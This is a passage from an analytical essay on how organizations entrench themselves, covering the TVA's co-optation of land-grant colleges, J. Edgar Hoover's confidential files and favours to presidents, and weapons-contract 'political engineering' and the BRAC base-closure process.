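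The valley's soil associations were an example of the formal kind. The TVA helped farmers organize and manage them, and by mid-1949 they served all but 10 of the valley's 125 counties. Their main activity was buying and handling fertilizer. The electric cooperatives, which delivered TVA power to farms, had more to decide, and Lilienthal loved to describe their meetings, which sometimes drew thousands of farmers. But the TVA still set the cooperatives' accounting standards and wholesale rates.

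The TVA co-opted the colleges informally. They had no seat on the board as institutions, but on farm matters they could get the TVA to do things it would not otherwise have done. Whether a group has that influence is probably the best test of which kind of co-optation has taken place, but outsiders will find it hard to apply. Formal co-optation produces elections, meetings and photographs, while the evidence of informal co-optation is in who gets appointed and in proposals that nobody makes because everyone knows who would object. Companies that seek local support today face the same choice between only holding meetings with local people and letting them influence decisions.

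The TVA explained all this with its "grass-roots" doctrine, which held that it worked through local institutions so that the people of the valley could "direct their own destinies". Selznick accepted that many officials believed the doctrine, but he also thought it protected them. An agency that belonged to the valley could argue that no department in Washington should absorb it, and Asterisk credits Lilienthal's version of this argument with keeping the TVA independent. The doctrine also protected the colleges, because anyone inside the TVA who complained about their influence seemed to be attacking local democracy.

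### The price

Selznick's best evidence that the colleges had real power is a change in the TVA's land policy. At first the TVA bought a wide strip around each new reservoir to prevent erosion and keep the shore open to the public. The agricultural staff disliked public ownership because it took land away from the farmers they served. They pressed the TVA to buy as little as it could, and it eventually gave way over the objections of its conservationists. Once the colleges' allies had a place inside the agency, they could influence decisions well beyond the fertilizer programme it had given them.

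The farm programme tended to help people who were already doing fairly well. A plan for improving a farm over several years was much more useful to an owner with some land and savings than to a tenant whose landlord chose the crop and might not renew the lease. The TVA's own history, *Scientists of the Soil*, reports a 35 percent increase in crop yields on 100 demonstration farms in western North Carolina. That figure may well be right, but those farmers had been willing and able to take part, so it is a poor guide to what the programme did for everybody else.

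Another New Deal agency, the Farm Security Administration, helped tenants and poor farmers, mainly with loans. The Farm Bureau campaigned against it. Selznick found that the TVA's agricultural staff took the Farm Bureau's side, even though the TVA and the Farm Security Administration served the same president and had many of the same liberal supporters. The staff were also cool towards the Soil Conservation Service, which bypassed the county agents by organizing farmers into districts of its own. They could not keep it out altogether, and by the late 1940s farmers had set up soil conservation districts in every valley county of Alabama and in parts of Tennessee and North Carolina.

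Black farmers fared worse. Southern senators had shaped the 1914 law that funded extension work. Whayne explains in *Black Farmers and the Agricultural Cooperative Extension Service* that the law permitted segregated programmes and sent the money through white institutions. The South also had Black land-grant colleges, but the TVA made its farm agreements with the white ones, and by handing its programme to them it adopted their colour bar.

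The colleges weren't solely to blame for this, because the TVA also discriminated in matters it controlled itself. It kept Black families out of Norris, the model town it built near its first dam. Grant (1989) argues in *TVA and Black Americans* that the agency planned a prosperous valley in which Black people would mostly remain subordinate. Civil rights groups, a federal committee on fair employment and some of the TVA's own staff tried to change its policies between 1933 and 1945, largely without success.

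Lilienthal probably thought the TVA was giving up little in the bargain. The agency could still build dams and sell electricity, and it kept close control of that work, using its own construction crews where most federal agencies hired contractors. Power also came to dominate its budget. Wildavsky puts its 1959 operating costs at about $187 million for power and $29 million for everything else. By that measure, the TVA had given up control of a small part of its work. But Congress had created it to develop a whole region, and the people who lost most from the bargain were among those with the strongest claim on its help.

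### Attempts to sell or shrink it

Dwight Eisenhower, who became president in 1953, called the TVA an example of "creeping socialism". He told his cabinet that he would like to sell it but doubted that he could, and he settled for limiting its growth. When the TVA wanted a new power station for the Memphis area, the administration instead backed the Dixon-Yates plan, named after the heads of two private utilities. Under the plan, a private plant in Arkansas would supply the power through a contract with the Atomic Energy Commission.

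The TVA's allies did not have the votes to stop the plan. In July 1954 the Senate approved Dixon-Yates-type contracts by 56 to 35. John McClellan, a Democratic senator from Arkansas, asked why the government should keep pouring millions into one valley while the rest of the country waited. The administration cancelled the contract in 1955 because Memphis had decided to build its own power station and because, as Barnes recalls in *TVA After 40 Years*, a Budget Bureau official pushing the plan was revealed to have ties to the bank financing it.

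Few people outside the valley paid attention. A Gallup poll at the height of the affair found that only a third of voters had any idea what it was about, and most of those had not decided whether the plan was good or bad. Olson's argument would predict this inattention when one region receives a benefit and the whole country pays for it.

Wildavsky gives three reasons why opponents who could win such votes still could not sell the TVA. A few members of Congress cared about it intensely. Its power system worked as a single unit, which would have made it hard to sell in pieces. It also supplied enormous amounts of electricity to defence installations, including the plants that enriched uranium for nuclear weapons. By the 1950s, then, the government's need for this electricity gave the TVA much of the protection that local allies had given it in the 1930s.

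The two sides settled in 1959. Congress let the TVA raise up to $750 million by selling bonds, so it no longer had to ask for an appropriation each time it wanted a power station. In exchange, the TVA accepted a legal limit on the area it could serve. Its opponents had stopped it from expanding, though they never got the sale they wanted. In Emerson's terms, the TVA depended less on Congress from then on because it had another source of money.

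Meanwhile, the valley came to depend on cheap power, a clear case of policy feedback. Barnes reports that by 1972 the TVA had cut the price of household electricity to a quarter of its 1933 level, and that a third of the region's homes had electric heating. Barry Goldwater, who suggested selling the TVA before he ran for president in 1964, lost Tennessee.

In 2013 Barack Obama, a Democrat, proposed in his budget a review that would consider selling some or all of the TVA, partly because the agency was approaching its $30 billion borrowing limit. Lamar Alexander, a Republican senator from Tennessee, objected that a sale might raise electricity bills, and no sale followed. In 2018 Donald Trump's administration proposed selling the TVA's transmission lines, and Alexander opposed that too. Most opponents of public power in the 1930s and 1950s had been Republicans, but a senator of either party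 had good reason to protect the TVA if his constituents bought their electricity from it.

Trump has since changed the TVA by replacing its board. In 2025 he dismissed three directors, which left the board with too few members to make major decisions. According to *TVA may be 'tripling' down on fossil fuels* (Eggers, 2026), he had appointed every member by August 2026, and the board had approved a draft plan that relies heavily on new gas plants. *Blackburn Took Campaign Gifts From TVA Board Nominees While Backing Their Candidacies* (Bose, 2026) reports that four of the nominees gave money to Tennessee senator Marsha Blackburn and other Republicans while the Senate was considering their nominations. Critics are also seeking changes short of a sale. In *More guardrails for TVA before it gets to spend more money!* (2026), the environmental group Appalachian Voices asks Congress to demand more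 openness from the TVA before raising its debt limit again.

### Arguments over Selznick's account

Critics often complain that Selznick wrote about organizations as though they were living things with needs. Particular people made the TVA's bargain with the colleges, and Harcourt Morgan might well have given them the programme even if nobody had threatened the TVA, since he had spent much of his career in one. Richard Colignon's *Power Plays* covers the same history and focuses on the conflict between New Deal factions that fought for control, some of which won by ruthless means.

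Selznick's evidence can't settle what the directors intended. He arrived almost ten years after they made the agreement, and he relied on interviews, internal papers and gossip, a method he admitted "opens the way for error". But his main finding does not depend on their motives. Even if Morgan acted purely out of conviction, the TVA still gained defenders and gave the colleges a say over its policies.

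It is harder to show that the defenders saved the TVA. Selznick studied only the TVA and had no similar agency without allies for comparison. Asterisk attributes the agency's early success mainly to good management, including strict tests for recruits and an accounting system well ahead of its time. Wildavsky pointed out that nobody, including Selznick, had analysed who supported the TVA in Congress. His own explanation of how it survived the 1950s does not single out the colleges. The evidence shows at most that they helped in the early years, before the TVA had much electricity to sell.

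In 1955 the sociologist Alvin Gouldner criticized Selznick as too pessimistic. He thought Selznick had looked only for the ways organizations betray democratic ideals, and so had found nothing else. Later research suggests that the drawback Selznick described is at least not unique to the TVA. In *Desperately Seeking Selznick*, Laurence O'Toole and Kenneth Meier analysed five years of performance data from 500 Texas school districts and found that the outside groups a district worked with could bias its actions towards its better-off clients. Nobody was trying to abolish the districts, so the study could not test how well outside support protects an organization. Looking back after fifty years in *On Sustaining Research Agendas* (2000), Selznick warned against letting co-optation compromise too many of an organization's goals, which implies that he thought some compromise may be worth it.

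By the 1970s the TVA had fallen out with many of the people it claimed to represent. American Heritage's *TVA It Ain't What It Used to Be* describes a revolt across the region at a time when national politicians were holding the agency up as a model. In 1967 the TVA had begun building the Tellico Dam, which flooded farms and Native American graves and made little economic sense. The agency survived because its customers could not easily buy power from anyone else.

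The TVA had been less secure in its first decade, so its allies could ask for more. A constituency that protects an organization also tends to capture the part it cares about. The colleges cared about farmers, land and county agents, and they left the dams and power stations to Lilienthal. But an official who wanted the TVA to help tenant farmers would first have had to oppose the agency's own protectors.

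## J. Edgar Hoover's FBI and its files

The TVA owed much of its early safety to groups that gained from it. J. Edgar Hoover, who ran the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) for almost 48 years, had supporters of that kind too. But another popular explanation for his long career is that politicians feared what he had on file about them.

Hoover took charge on 10 May 1924 and died in office on 2 May 1972, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FBI Director Nominations, 1973-2017*. Attorney General Harlan Stone had chosen him as a reformer. *Hoover and the FBI* says that Stone told him to remove political hacks and to investigate only violations of federal law. Hoover had no fixed term, and any of the eight presidents he served under could have dismissed him. Few people wanted to abolish the FBI itself, so it was mainly Hoover's control of the agency that became entrenched.

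### Weber on official secrets

The German sociologist Max Weber, who died in 1920, gave the classic account of why politicians find it hard to control their officials. His *Bureaucracy* describes the politician as "a dilettante facing the expert". Officials know the work because they do it every day, and they add to this advantage by keeping their knowledge and intentions secret. Weber accepted that diplomats and soldiers need some secrecy, but he thought officials kept far more secret than they needed to because secrecy shields them from criticism. In a passage that Harper's *Weber* (2009) reprints, he adds that they resist a parliament's own investigations because a badly informed parliament is weak.

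Max Weber did not think that being needed was enough to give anyone power, because slaves had been indispensable to some economies and had remained slaves. He also observed that a bureaucracy will work for whoever controls it. When Bismarck resigned as German chancellor, he was surprised to see his ministers carry on as though little had changed. By this reasoning, the government's need for the FBI protected the Bureau but did little for Hoover, because the agents would have obeyed another director.

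Weber was writing about knowledge of the work, like the knowledge Crozier's maintenance workers had of their machines. Hoover also had information about his overseers. The distinction applies to AI companies too, since they know things about their users as well as their models. Overseers who don't understand an agency's work can't judge it, but even those who judge it correctly may say nothing if they fear what the agency knows about them.

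Congress knew little about the FBI's intelligence work while Hoover was alive. A Senate committee under Frank Church investigated the FBI, the CIA and other agencies in 1975 and 1976. The Church Committee's *Supplementary Detailed Staff Reports on Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976) says that Congress had never before made a substantial inquiry into the FBI's intelligence work. The secrecy outlasted Hoover, as Weber would have expected. In June 1974 the chairman of the House Judiciary Committee asked Congress's auditors to review the Bureau's operations, and almost six months later they still had no access to its files.

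### The separate files

Hoover kept some of his most sensitive papers in his own office, in what he called the Official and Confidential File. Theoharis and Schipper (1990), in *The J. Edgar Hoover Official and Confidential File*, count 164 folders and about 17,700 pages. The FBI indexed its central records, so Congress could subpoena them and senior Justice Department officials could ask to see them. Hoover could destroy a paper kept outside that index without leaving any record that it had existed.

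The FBI's *J. Edgar Hoover's "Official & Confidential" Files* (2005) gives more innocent reasons for the files. Hoover wanted papers he often used close at hand, and he wanted to prevent leaks that could ruin cases, careers and reputations. Only he and his secretary, Helen Gandy, had access. These reasons may explain many of the folders, but not why he also kept records there of break-ins that his own officials called "clearly illegal".

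The file held damaging material on Eleanor Roosevelt, John F. Kennedy, the Democratic presidential candidate Adlai Stevenson and many others. It also held book reviews and the background check from when a young Richard Nixon applied to become an FBI agent. The FBI counted 68 pages on Nixon and 1,112 on Inga Arvad, a journalist who had an affair with Kennedy during the Second World War. The largest item is 4,881 pages of wiretap summaries that Hoover sent to the White House, so more than a quarter of the file records a service to the president.

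After Hoover's death, Gandy followed his earlier orders and destroyed a second file, called Personal and Confidential. She testified that it was purely personal. Theoharis doubts this, because Hoover had moved eight folders out of it in late 1971 and all eight concerned official business. An internal FBI inquiry, which the Church Committee published, found that Gandy had spent about two months going through some 35 drawers of papers at Hoover's house. One truck driver insisted that he had delivered 20 to 25 full filing cabinets there, but nobody else remembered them. Because the papers are gone, speculation about their contents is hard to disprove.

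Gandy told the same inquiry that the surviving file was "not active", and a colleague agreed that people very seldom needed anything from it. Both women had worked for Hoover and had reason to protect him. If they were right, though, he did not routinely use the folders against people.

### Favours and fear

Politicians could learn about the files without seeing one. In the Church Committee's *Political Abuse of Intelligence Information*, a former FBI official explains that the Bureau's Crime Records Division summarized the files on every newly elected governor and member of Congress. The division used these summaries for "congressional liaison", which included "selling" hostile members on "liking the FBI". Francis Biddle, an attorney general under Franklin Roosevelt, recalled that Hoover told him embarrassing stories about other cabinet members. Biddle enjoyed them, but anyone who heard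 such stories could guess that Hoover might also have some about the listener.

Hale Boggs, the Democratic leader in the House, said in April 1971 that politicians could lose their freedom "quite as effectively by the fear of surveillance as by the fact". He also said that the FBI had tapped his telephone. A reply in the Congressional Record cited a newspaper survey in which no member who responded, Boggs included, had found a tap. The survey shows that the fear could spread without evidence, though it does not prove that there were no taps.

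The FBI's favours to presidents are much better documented. In 1940 Roosevelt had the FBI file the names of people who sent him critical telegrams. The Bureau gave Eisenhower's White House inside information on lobbying by the NAACP, the civil rights organization, and it gave the Kennedy administration wiretaps that helped it pass a sugar bill. Before the 1964 election, Lyndon Johnson's staff asked the FBI for checks on everyone in the Senate office of his opponent, Barry Goldwater. At that year's Democratic convention, FBI agents reported on Martin Luther King's negotiating strategy. Cartha DeLoach, the FBI official in charge there, reportedly told an agent after a call about the president's image that "this doesn't do the Bureau any harm".

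Hoover sometimes refused, as when an aide to Vice President Hubert Humphrey asked for a similar squad at the 1968 convention. But he supplied political intelligence to presidents of both parties, which gave them a reason to keep him. The Church Committee concluded that the effect was to "entrench the Bureau's own position in the political structure".

Politicians who ask for improper favours also become vulnerable, because the request itself could damage them if it came out. President Johnson wanted the FBI to look into officials who had secretly recorded a witness's conversations with Bobby Baker, Johnson's former aide. The White House asked the Bureau to keep no record of the request, but DeLoach made one anyway. He said he thought any White House instruction ought to be on record, which is a respectable rule for a civil servant, but the record also gave the Bureau proof of what the president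 had asked for.

There is less evidence that Hoover blackmailed politicians outright, though he is often said to have done so. The best-known story concerns John F. Kennedy and Judith Campbell, who was also close to the gangster Sam Giancana. Hoover sent the administration a memo about her in 1962 and then met the president on 22 March. No minutes of the meeting exist, according to EBSCO. Hoover may have threatened Kennedy, or he may have warned him about a real danger, but even a warning might have worked as a threat because Hoover had his files.

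In a 2022 opinion piece for The Washington Times, Ronald Kessler describes how the Bureau let members of Congress know it had material on them. He relies partly on William Sullivan, a former assistant director. Sullivan was in a position to know, but Hoover had forced him out, so his testimony needs support from documents.

### Nixon's attempt in 1971

Between 1969 and 1971 the FBI tapped the telephones of 14 officials and three journalists for the Nixon White House. The stated purpose was to find who was leaking classified information, but two of the targets were domestic policy advisers with no access to foreign policy papers. Sullivan, who had carried out the instructions for the taps, fell out with Hoover in 1971. Before leaving, he gave the records to Robert Mardian, an assistant attorney general. MuckRock's *J. Edgar Hoover's gambit to force his enemies into retirement* argues that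 Sullivan's removal set off a reaction that nearly ended Hoover's career.

On 8 October Nixon discussed the problem with Attorney General John Mitchell and his adviser John Ehrlichman. In the Nixon Library's *Conversation No. 587-3*, Mitchell complains that Hoover is "tearing the place up" to find the wiretap records. Ehrlichman explains that the records give Hoover "leverage" over Mitchell and the president because the taps were illegal. He warns that if Hoover has a copy, "he'll beat you over the head with it."

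Nixon wanted Hoover, who was 76, to retire with honour before he became an issue in the 1972 election. When Nixon had raised the subject earlier, Hoover had said he would resign if Nixon thought his presence would hurt the campaign, then talked about his support in Congress. Nixon took this as a polite refusal, and it left him responsible for the decision. He told Mitchell and Ehrlichman that firing Hoover would cause an uproar and that Hoover had to leave "of his own volition", but he expected Hoover to stay until he was 100.

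They returned to the subject on 25 October, after Nixon had read a memo on Hoover by Gordon Liddy, a former FBI agent. In the Nixon Library's *Transcript of a Recording of a Meeting in the Oval Office*, Nixon says the memo makes a stronger case for leaving Hoover alone than for acting. He says Hoover might "pull down the temple with him, including me", but doubts Hoover would want to.

Most of that conversation was about the more ordinary difficulty of getting a successor confirmed. A 1968 law required the Senate to confirm the next director, and Nixon expected a worse fight than he had faced over his Supreme Court nominees. He therefore proposed that Hoover announce his retirement for the start of 1973 and leave the choice of a successor to whoever won the election. Ehrlichman liked the idea. Removing Hoover would not have ended the risk of exposure, however, because others knew about the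 taps. Both men worried about Sullivan, who was one of them. Nixon asked, "Will he rat on us?" and Ehrlichman replied that it depended on how they treated him.

Nixon did not carry out the plan, and Hoover was still director when he died six months later. Hoover may have thought in 1971 that he was about to lose his job. He moved the eight folders that October and November, and he had told Gandy to give the Official and Confidential File to whoever ran the Bureau after him. The timing suggests that he was preparing for a successor, but he might also have been tidying up after the loss of the wiretap records.

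The tapes suggest more than one reason for Nixon's retreat. They show that by 8 October the White House believed it had all the FBI's copies of the wiretap records. Hoover could still have talked about the taps, but he would have found it harder to prove anything. Nixon nevertheless remained cautious, and he kept returning to the public reaction, the election and the Senate. He feared disclosure, but that was probably not his main reason for keeping Hoover.

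The 1968 law also made Hoover harder to replace, which Congress probably did not want. Its supporters hoped to strengthen oversight of the FBI, but it placed no new limit on Hoover. The law applied only to his successors, as the Congressional Research Service's *FBI Director* (2013) explains.

### Popularity against the files

Hoover helped create his own popularity. The Crime Records Division, which checked up on new members of Congress, also supplied material to authors and journalists, reviewed television scripts and publicized the "ten most wanted" fugitives. Its head kept a list of "press friends" in his desk. The Bureau sometimes refused to help reporters who criticized it. Its list of hostile people whom staff were not to contact eventually reached 332 names.

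The FBI also compiled the national crime figures from 1930 on. Rising crime supported Hoover's requests for more agents, while the Bureau's totals of convictions and recovered stolen cars showed what its agents had achieved. Few members of Congress had other figures to compare with his. In 1962 Time reported that he always got the money he wanted "without a murmur from Congress".

The historian Beverly Gage, who spent 13 years on a biography of Hoover, thinks this public support has been underrated. She says in PBS's *Beverly Gage* that Hoover had files on prominent politicians, but that they were only one source of his power, alongside public relations and political ties. NPR's *Biography traces public support for J. Edgar Hoover* (2022) reports her finding that presidents, members of Congress and much of the public understood and approved of much of what he did. Kessler objects that she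 takes the files too lightly.

Gage's explanation fits the 1971 tapes better. Blackmail also can't easily explain why so many ordinary people admired Hoover, since he had no files on most of them. But his reputation depended on secrecy. The public did not know that his agents committed burglaries, or that they ran a programme, COINTELPRO, to disrupt political groups, including by planting hostile stories in the press. The files that mattered most to his survival may therefore have been those about the FBI's own conduct. Activists stole files from an FBI office in Pennsylvania in March 1971 and sent them to newspapers, and the Senate investigation later revealed much more. According to the Niskanen Center's *The paradoxical life of J. Edgar Hoover, with Beverly Gage*, he went from one of the most admired Americans to "one of the most reviled".

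### Limits on later directors

In 1976 Congress limited FBI directors to a single ten-year term. The Senate Judiciary Committee (1974) had said that an earlier version of the limit was meant to protect the director from improper pressure by superiors and to stop a director from becoming "too independent and unresponsive". Lawfare's *Why Did Congress Set a Ten Year Term for the FBI Director* (2024) calls the ten-year term both a ceiling and a floor.

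The term limit has largely held. Congress made an exception in 2011, when it let Robert Mueller serve two more years at Barack Obama's request, as the Congressional Research Service's *FBI Director* (2017) describes. No director since Hoover has come close to his 48 years.

The law does much less to protect a director's tenure than to limit it. The Congressional Research Service's *FBI Directorship* (2011) makes plain that the law sets no conditions on dismissal. Bill Clinton dismissed William Sessions in 1993, and Donald Trump dismissed James Comey in 2017. Christopher Wray resigned in January 2025, with more than two years of his term left, after Trump announced plans to replace him. The term limit makes it hard for a director to become another Hoover, but a president can still replace a director with someone more obedient.

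Congress also set up permanent intelligence committees to find out what the agencies were doing, in the Senate in 1976 and in the House in 1977. Their staff can read secret documents, which answers Weber's complaint about the uninformed parliament. But committee members usually can't tell the public what they learn. For years they knew that the government was collecting the telephone records of millions of Americans, but most voters found out only in 2013, when Edward Snowden, a National Security Agency contractor, leaked documents.

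The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 generally requires the government to get an order from a special court before wiretapping someone in the United States for foreign intelligence. The court usually hears only the government's side, so it depends on the FBI to tell it the truth. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors or omissions in the FBI's applications to wiretap Carter Page, a former Trump campaign adviser.

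A later amendment allows the government to collect the communications of foreigners abroad without individual court orders, and these often include messages to and from Americans. In 2022 an FBI analyst searched this material for the names of a US senator and a state senator without meeting the required standard. The searches resembled the name checks of Hoover's time, but Justice Department reviewers discovered them and told the court, which released its opinion the following year.

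## Weapons contracts, military bases and the commission that closed them

The TVA's defenders lived in one valley, so senators from other regions could ask why the rest of the country should pay for the TVA. The maker of a large weapon can avoid that problem by choosing suppliers in almost every state. It can do this openly, and some manufacturers have given Congress a map of the jobs at stake.

### Political engineering

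*Defense Power Games* (1990), by the Pentagon analyst Franklin Spinney, describes two practices that protect expensive weapons from cancellation. In "front loading", planners ask Congress for a modest first payment and understate what the programme will cost later. In "political engineering", they spread the contracts over as many important congressional districts as possible.

Congress approves the programme while it still looks cheap. The main contractor then signs up suppliers around the country, so by the time the true cost emerges, cancellation would put people out of work in dozens of states. If Olson is right, the suppliers should then organize better than the taxpayers. Spinney thought both practices favour complicated weapons, because such weapons have less predictable costs and more parts to subcontract.

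One of his examples is the B-2 stealth bomber. In July 1989, when some members of Congress were organizing to cancel it, its manufacturer, Northrop, released previously secret data on the jobs and profits at risk in 46 states and 383 of the 435 congressional districts. Ron Dellums, who chaired the House subcommittee on military research, complained that the bomber was being "shopped like a piece of meat". Having work in so many districts protected the program only partially, as the Air Force had planned to buy 132 of the bombers and ended up with 21.

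Spinney also recounts Navy secretary John Lehman's boast in 1982 that it was "too late" to stop his plan for a 600-ship navy because he and his colleagues had front-loaded the budget. He was wrong. The plan assumed a defence budget of $401 billion in 1987, but Congress provided $286 billion, and by 1990 the Pentagon was planning for 488 ships. The government mostly dealt with the shortfall by buying fewer of each weapon per year, and between 1983 and 1987 it cancelled only one major weapon, an anti-aircraft gun that performed badly. Buying fewer kept the factories open but raised the price of each ship or aircraft. Political engineering therefore seems to have protected production lines better than the total budget.

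### The B-1 bomber

Contracts for the B-1 bomber eventually went to about 5,200 companies in 48 states. In the mid-1970s, as Congress began to doubt the need for the aircraft, Air Force officers and executives from the manufacturer, Rockwell International, planned a joint lobbying campaign that emphasized the bomber's economic benefits.

President Carter cancelled the bomber anyway in June 1977. By then Rockwell had built three prototypes, according to Weapons and Warfare's *President Nixon's entry into the White House in early 1969*, and Carter acted partly because he expected a stealth bomber to replace it. Congress accepted the decision, though the House did not cancel the last of the production money until the following February.

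But Carter let the flight tests continue, so Rockwell kept its prototypes, its design and some of its engineers. In October 1981 President Reagan ordered 100 of a revised version, the B-1B. Vought, which made the rear of the fuselage, won the largest subcontract in its history. The Los Angeles Times (1993) reported that within six years the project employed 55,000 people nationwide, more than 7,500 of them in Palmdale, California. Some had left minimum-wage jobs and now earned enough to buy a new house, so they had much more to lose from a second cancellation than anyone had from the first.

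The suppliers may have helped bring the bomber back, but they probably weren't the main reason. Reagan had campaigned on rebuilding the armed forces, and the B-1 was the only new bomber that was nearly ready. The case is better evidence that a removal is easy to reverse when it leaves the design and the supplier in place.

### The F-22 fighter

The Air Force began developing the F-22 in the 1980s to defeat the next generation of Soviet fighters. It first hoped to buy 750, but successive reviews cut that to 183. *Air Force F-22 Fighter Program* (Gertler, 2009) gives a Pentagon estimate of $64.5 billion for those 183 aircraft, or about $350 million each, including development. Congress later paid for four more, and in 2009 Defense Secretary Robert Gates recommended ending production at 187.

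Almost all the job figures in the F-22 debate came from Lockheed Martin, the main contractor. It counted 8,800 jobs at its own plants and those of its two largest partners, and used purchase orders to estimate another 16,200 at suppliers. It then multiplied this total of 25,000 by 2.8 to get 70,000 "indirect" jobs elsewhere in the economy, a technique also common in forecasts of data centre jobs. The machinists' union, IAM, added the direct and supplier jobs to the indirect ones in *Machinists Vow to Continue Fight for F-22 Funding* (2009) and warned that more than 95,000 jobs in 44 states were at risk. This overstated the risk, because many people in indirect jobs, such as shop assistants near the factories, would have had other customers.

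The jobs were also less widely spread than Lockheed's map suggested. The map showed about 1,040 suppliers in 44 states, but seven states had more than three-quarters of the direct jobs. The other 37 averaged about 160 jobs each, and a few had fewer than 25. A senator from one of those 37 states was unlikely to lose an election over so few jobs.

The defence committees in both houses voted to buy more F-22s. President Obama promised to veto any bill that funded them, and Gates, Vice President Joe Biden and the White House chief of staff all lobbied senators. Saxby Chambliss, a Republican from Georgia, where Lockheed assembled the aircraft, said he had "never seen the White House lobby like they've lobbied on this issue" (WBUR, 2009). On 21 July the Senate voted 58 to 40 to remove funding for more aircraft, a total of $1.75 billion (Baker, 2009, *Obama praises Senate vote on F-22 funding*).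 Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Washington Watch* reports that John Murtha, who controlled the defence budget in the House and supported the F-22, thought the vote had "ended the debate".

Several things weakened the F-22's defenders. The Pentagon's leaders did not want more of the aircraft and said they would rather fund other things, including 22,000 more soldiers. Lockheed was also the main contractor for the newer F-35, as *Senate Agrees To Halt F-22 Spending* notes, so it had less reason to fight the Pentagon, its biggest customer. But only about 11 percent of the F-22's direct suppliers also worked on the F-35.

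Job losses were also awkward to cite in public. A senator who expected Connecticut to lose some 2,000 jobs conceded in the Congressional Record that this "is not a legitimate argument to make to 99 of my colleagues", and argued instead that the country would lose industrial skills it might need later.

Manufacturers still use the method. The watchdog group POGO has applied Spinney's term to the B-21, the Air Force's newest bomber, because its suppliers are spread across many states and congressional districts.

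### Whether local contracts change votes

Spinney assumed that political engineering changes votes but did not test this. Political scientists have tested it, usually by checking whether the value of local contracts predicts how members of Congress vote on a weapon, after allowing for their party and general views on defence.

Studies of whether defence contracts influence votes in Congress have mostly found weak effects. In 1974 Robert Bernstein and William Anthony reported that ideology explained Senate votes on an anti-missile system much better than contracts did. Richard Fleisher's 1985 study of Senate votes on the B-1 also found that ideology mattered more, and James Lindsay reached a similar conclusion about nuclear weapons programmes in 1990. Kenneth Mayer, in his 1991 book on the politics of defence contracting, found little sign that the Pentagon steers contracts to win votes. Rebecca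 Thorpe's *The American Warfare State* (2014) offers more support for Spinney's view, since it found more support for military spending among members whose districts relied heavily on defence work and had few other industries.

These studies could miss part of the effect. If a weapon has suppliers in almost every district, researchers have few districts without contracts to use as a comparison. They also usually measure ideology from a member's past votes, which local jobs may have influenced too. The hardest problem is that Congress votes on a cancellation only when somebody thinks it might pass, so if contracts discourage members from proposing one, there is no vote to study.

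Contracts probably influence a member of Congress most when they make up a large share of the local economy and the member has no strong opinion about the weapon. The evidence doesn't support the popular view that a weapon can't be canceled if it provides jobs in every district.

### Why bases stopped closing after 1977

A military base is a better test of local dependence because most of its jobs are in one place. For most of American history, presidents opened and closed bases much as they liked. In the 1960s and 1970s, the Pentagon closed many bases it no longer needed after the Second World War. Congress responded in 1977 with a law that made closures much harder.

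The law allowed closures, but it required the Pentagon to notify Congress, study the likely effects of closing any sizeable base, and then wait before acting. Opponents could challenge the studies in court on environmental grounds or for being incomplete. The Heritage Foundation's *Guidelines for a Better—and Necessary—Round of BRAC* explains that the procedure gave opponents in Congress early warning and time to organize. It quotes George Schlossberg, a former Pentagon lawyer, as saying that the law "throttled base closures". Almost no major base in the United States closed over the next decade.

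Members of Congress could agree that the country had too many bases and still each defend their own. A member might lose the next election for failing to save a local base but would get little credit for helping to close one elsewhere. Members therefore had good reason to help each other keep their bases open.

### One list and one vote

In May 1988 the defense secretary set up a commission to choose bases for closure, and in October Congress passed a law to put its choices into effect. The first round worked, but according to Congressional Research Service's *Military Base Closures* it led to complaints of partisanship. A 1990 law created a more independent process, called Base Realignment and Closure (BRAC). Congressional Research Service's *Base Closure and Realignment (BRAC)* describes how it works:

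1. Congress authorizes a round before anyone knows which bases will be on the list.
2. The government publishes the criteria. For the 2005 round Congress wrote them into law. Military value came first, ahead of savings, the effect on local economies and the environment.
3. The defense secretary applies the criteria and sends a list to the commission. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, checks the data.
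4. The commission visits bases and holds public hearings, typically for about four months. The president appoints its members in consultation with congressional leaders, and the Senate confirms them. They can change the list if the secretary has departed substantially from the criteria.
5. The president accepts the whole list or sends it back. The round ends if the president never forwards a list to Congress.
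6. Congress has 45 days to reject the whole list. If it does nothing, the closures become binding, and the Pentagon must begin within two years and finish within six.

The last step made delay work against opponents, who could use it under the 1977 law to keep a base open. Under BRAC, they had to pass a resolution through both houses in 45 days to stop closures, and the president could veto it.

To see why the single vote matters, suppose a legislature has five members, each with an unneeded base at home. Closing a base costs its district $40 million a year in lost income but saves the government $50 million a year, which the five districts share equally.

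| What closes | District that keeps its base | District that loses its base |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | |
| All five bases | | +$10 million |
| All except A's | +$40 million | $0 |
| Only D's and E's | +$20 million | -$20 million |

Every district gains $10 million if all five bases close, because it receives $50 million in savings and loses $40 million. But each member would do even better if only the other four bases closed. If the members can amend the list, A, B and C have the votes to take their own bases off it, which leaves D and E much worse off. Any three members could make such a deal, so nobody can be sure of being included. If losing a base alone could end a member's career, all five may prefer to agree that nothing closes.

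If members can't amend the list, each one chooses between gaining $10 million and gaining nothing, so all five should accept it. Real lists are even easier to pass, since most members have no base on them. A member whose base is listed can vote against the list and tell voters so, with little effect on the outcome. In 2005 the House voted 324 to 85 against rejecting the list, and Congress has never rejected one.

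The example assumes that the closures save more than they cost and that members of Congress believe the estimates. It also leaves out the commission, which a base's local defenders could still lobby. In 2005 the Pentagon wanted to close Ellsworth Air Force Base, home to many of the B-1 bombers, but South Dakota's politicians persuaded the commission to keep it open.

The government also compensated communities that lost a base. It paid for planning and could hand over the land cheaply or free if the community agreed to use it to create jobs. *BRAC overview* (Pentz, 2018) reports that most communities that lost bases in the first four rounds had recovered or were recovering. Taxpayers for Common Sense's *BRAC Fact Sheet* (2025) also gives an optimistic account, although its figures show that incomes in affected areas rose by $4,220 after the announcements, less than the national rise of $5,655.

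### What the closures cost and saved

The five rounds closed about 120 major bases. In the table below, the closure counts for the first four rounds come from EPA's *Comparing BRAC Rounds* (2013), and the 2005 count comes from GAO's *Military Bases* (2018). The dollar figures, in billions, come from GAO's *Base Realignment and Closure* (2022).

| Round | Major bases closed | Pentagon's first cost estimate | Spent by September 2020 | Claimed savings per year |
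|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 16 | 3.6 | 3.8 | 1.0 |
| 1991 | 26 | 5.6 | 7.6 | 2.3 |
| 1993 | 28 | 8.2 | 8.7 | 2.7 |
| 1995 | 27 | 6.1 | 8.1 | 1.9 |
| 2005 | 23 | 18.3 | 35.9 | 4.0 |
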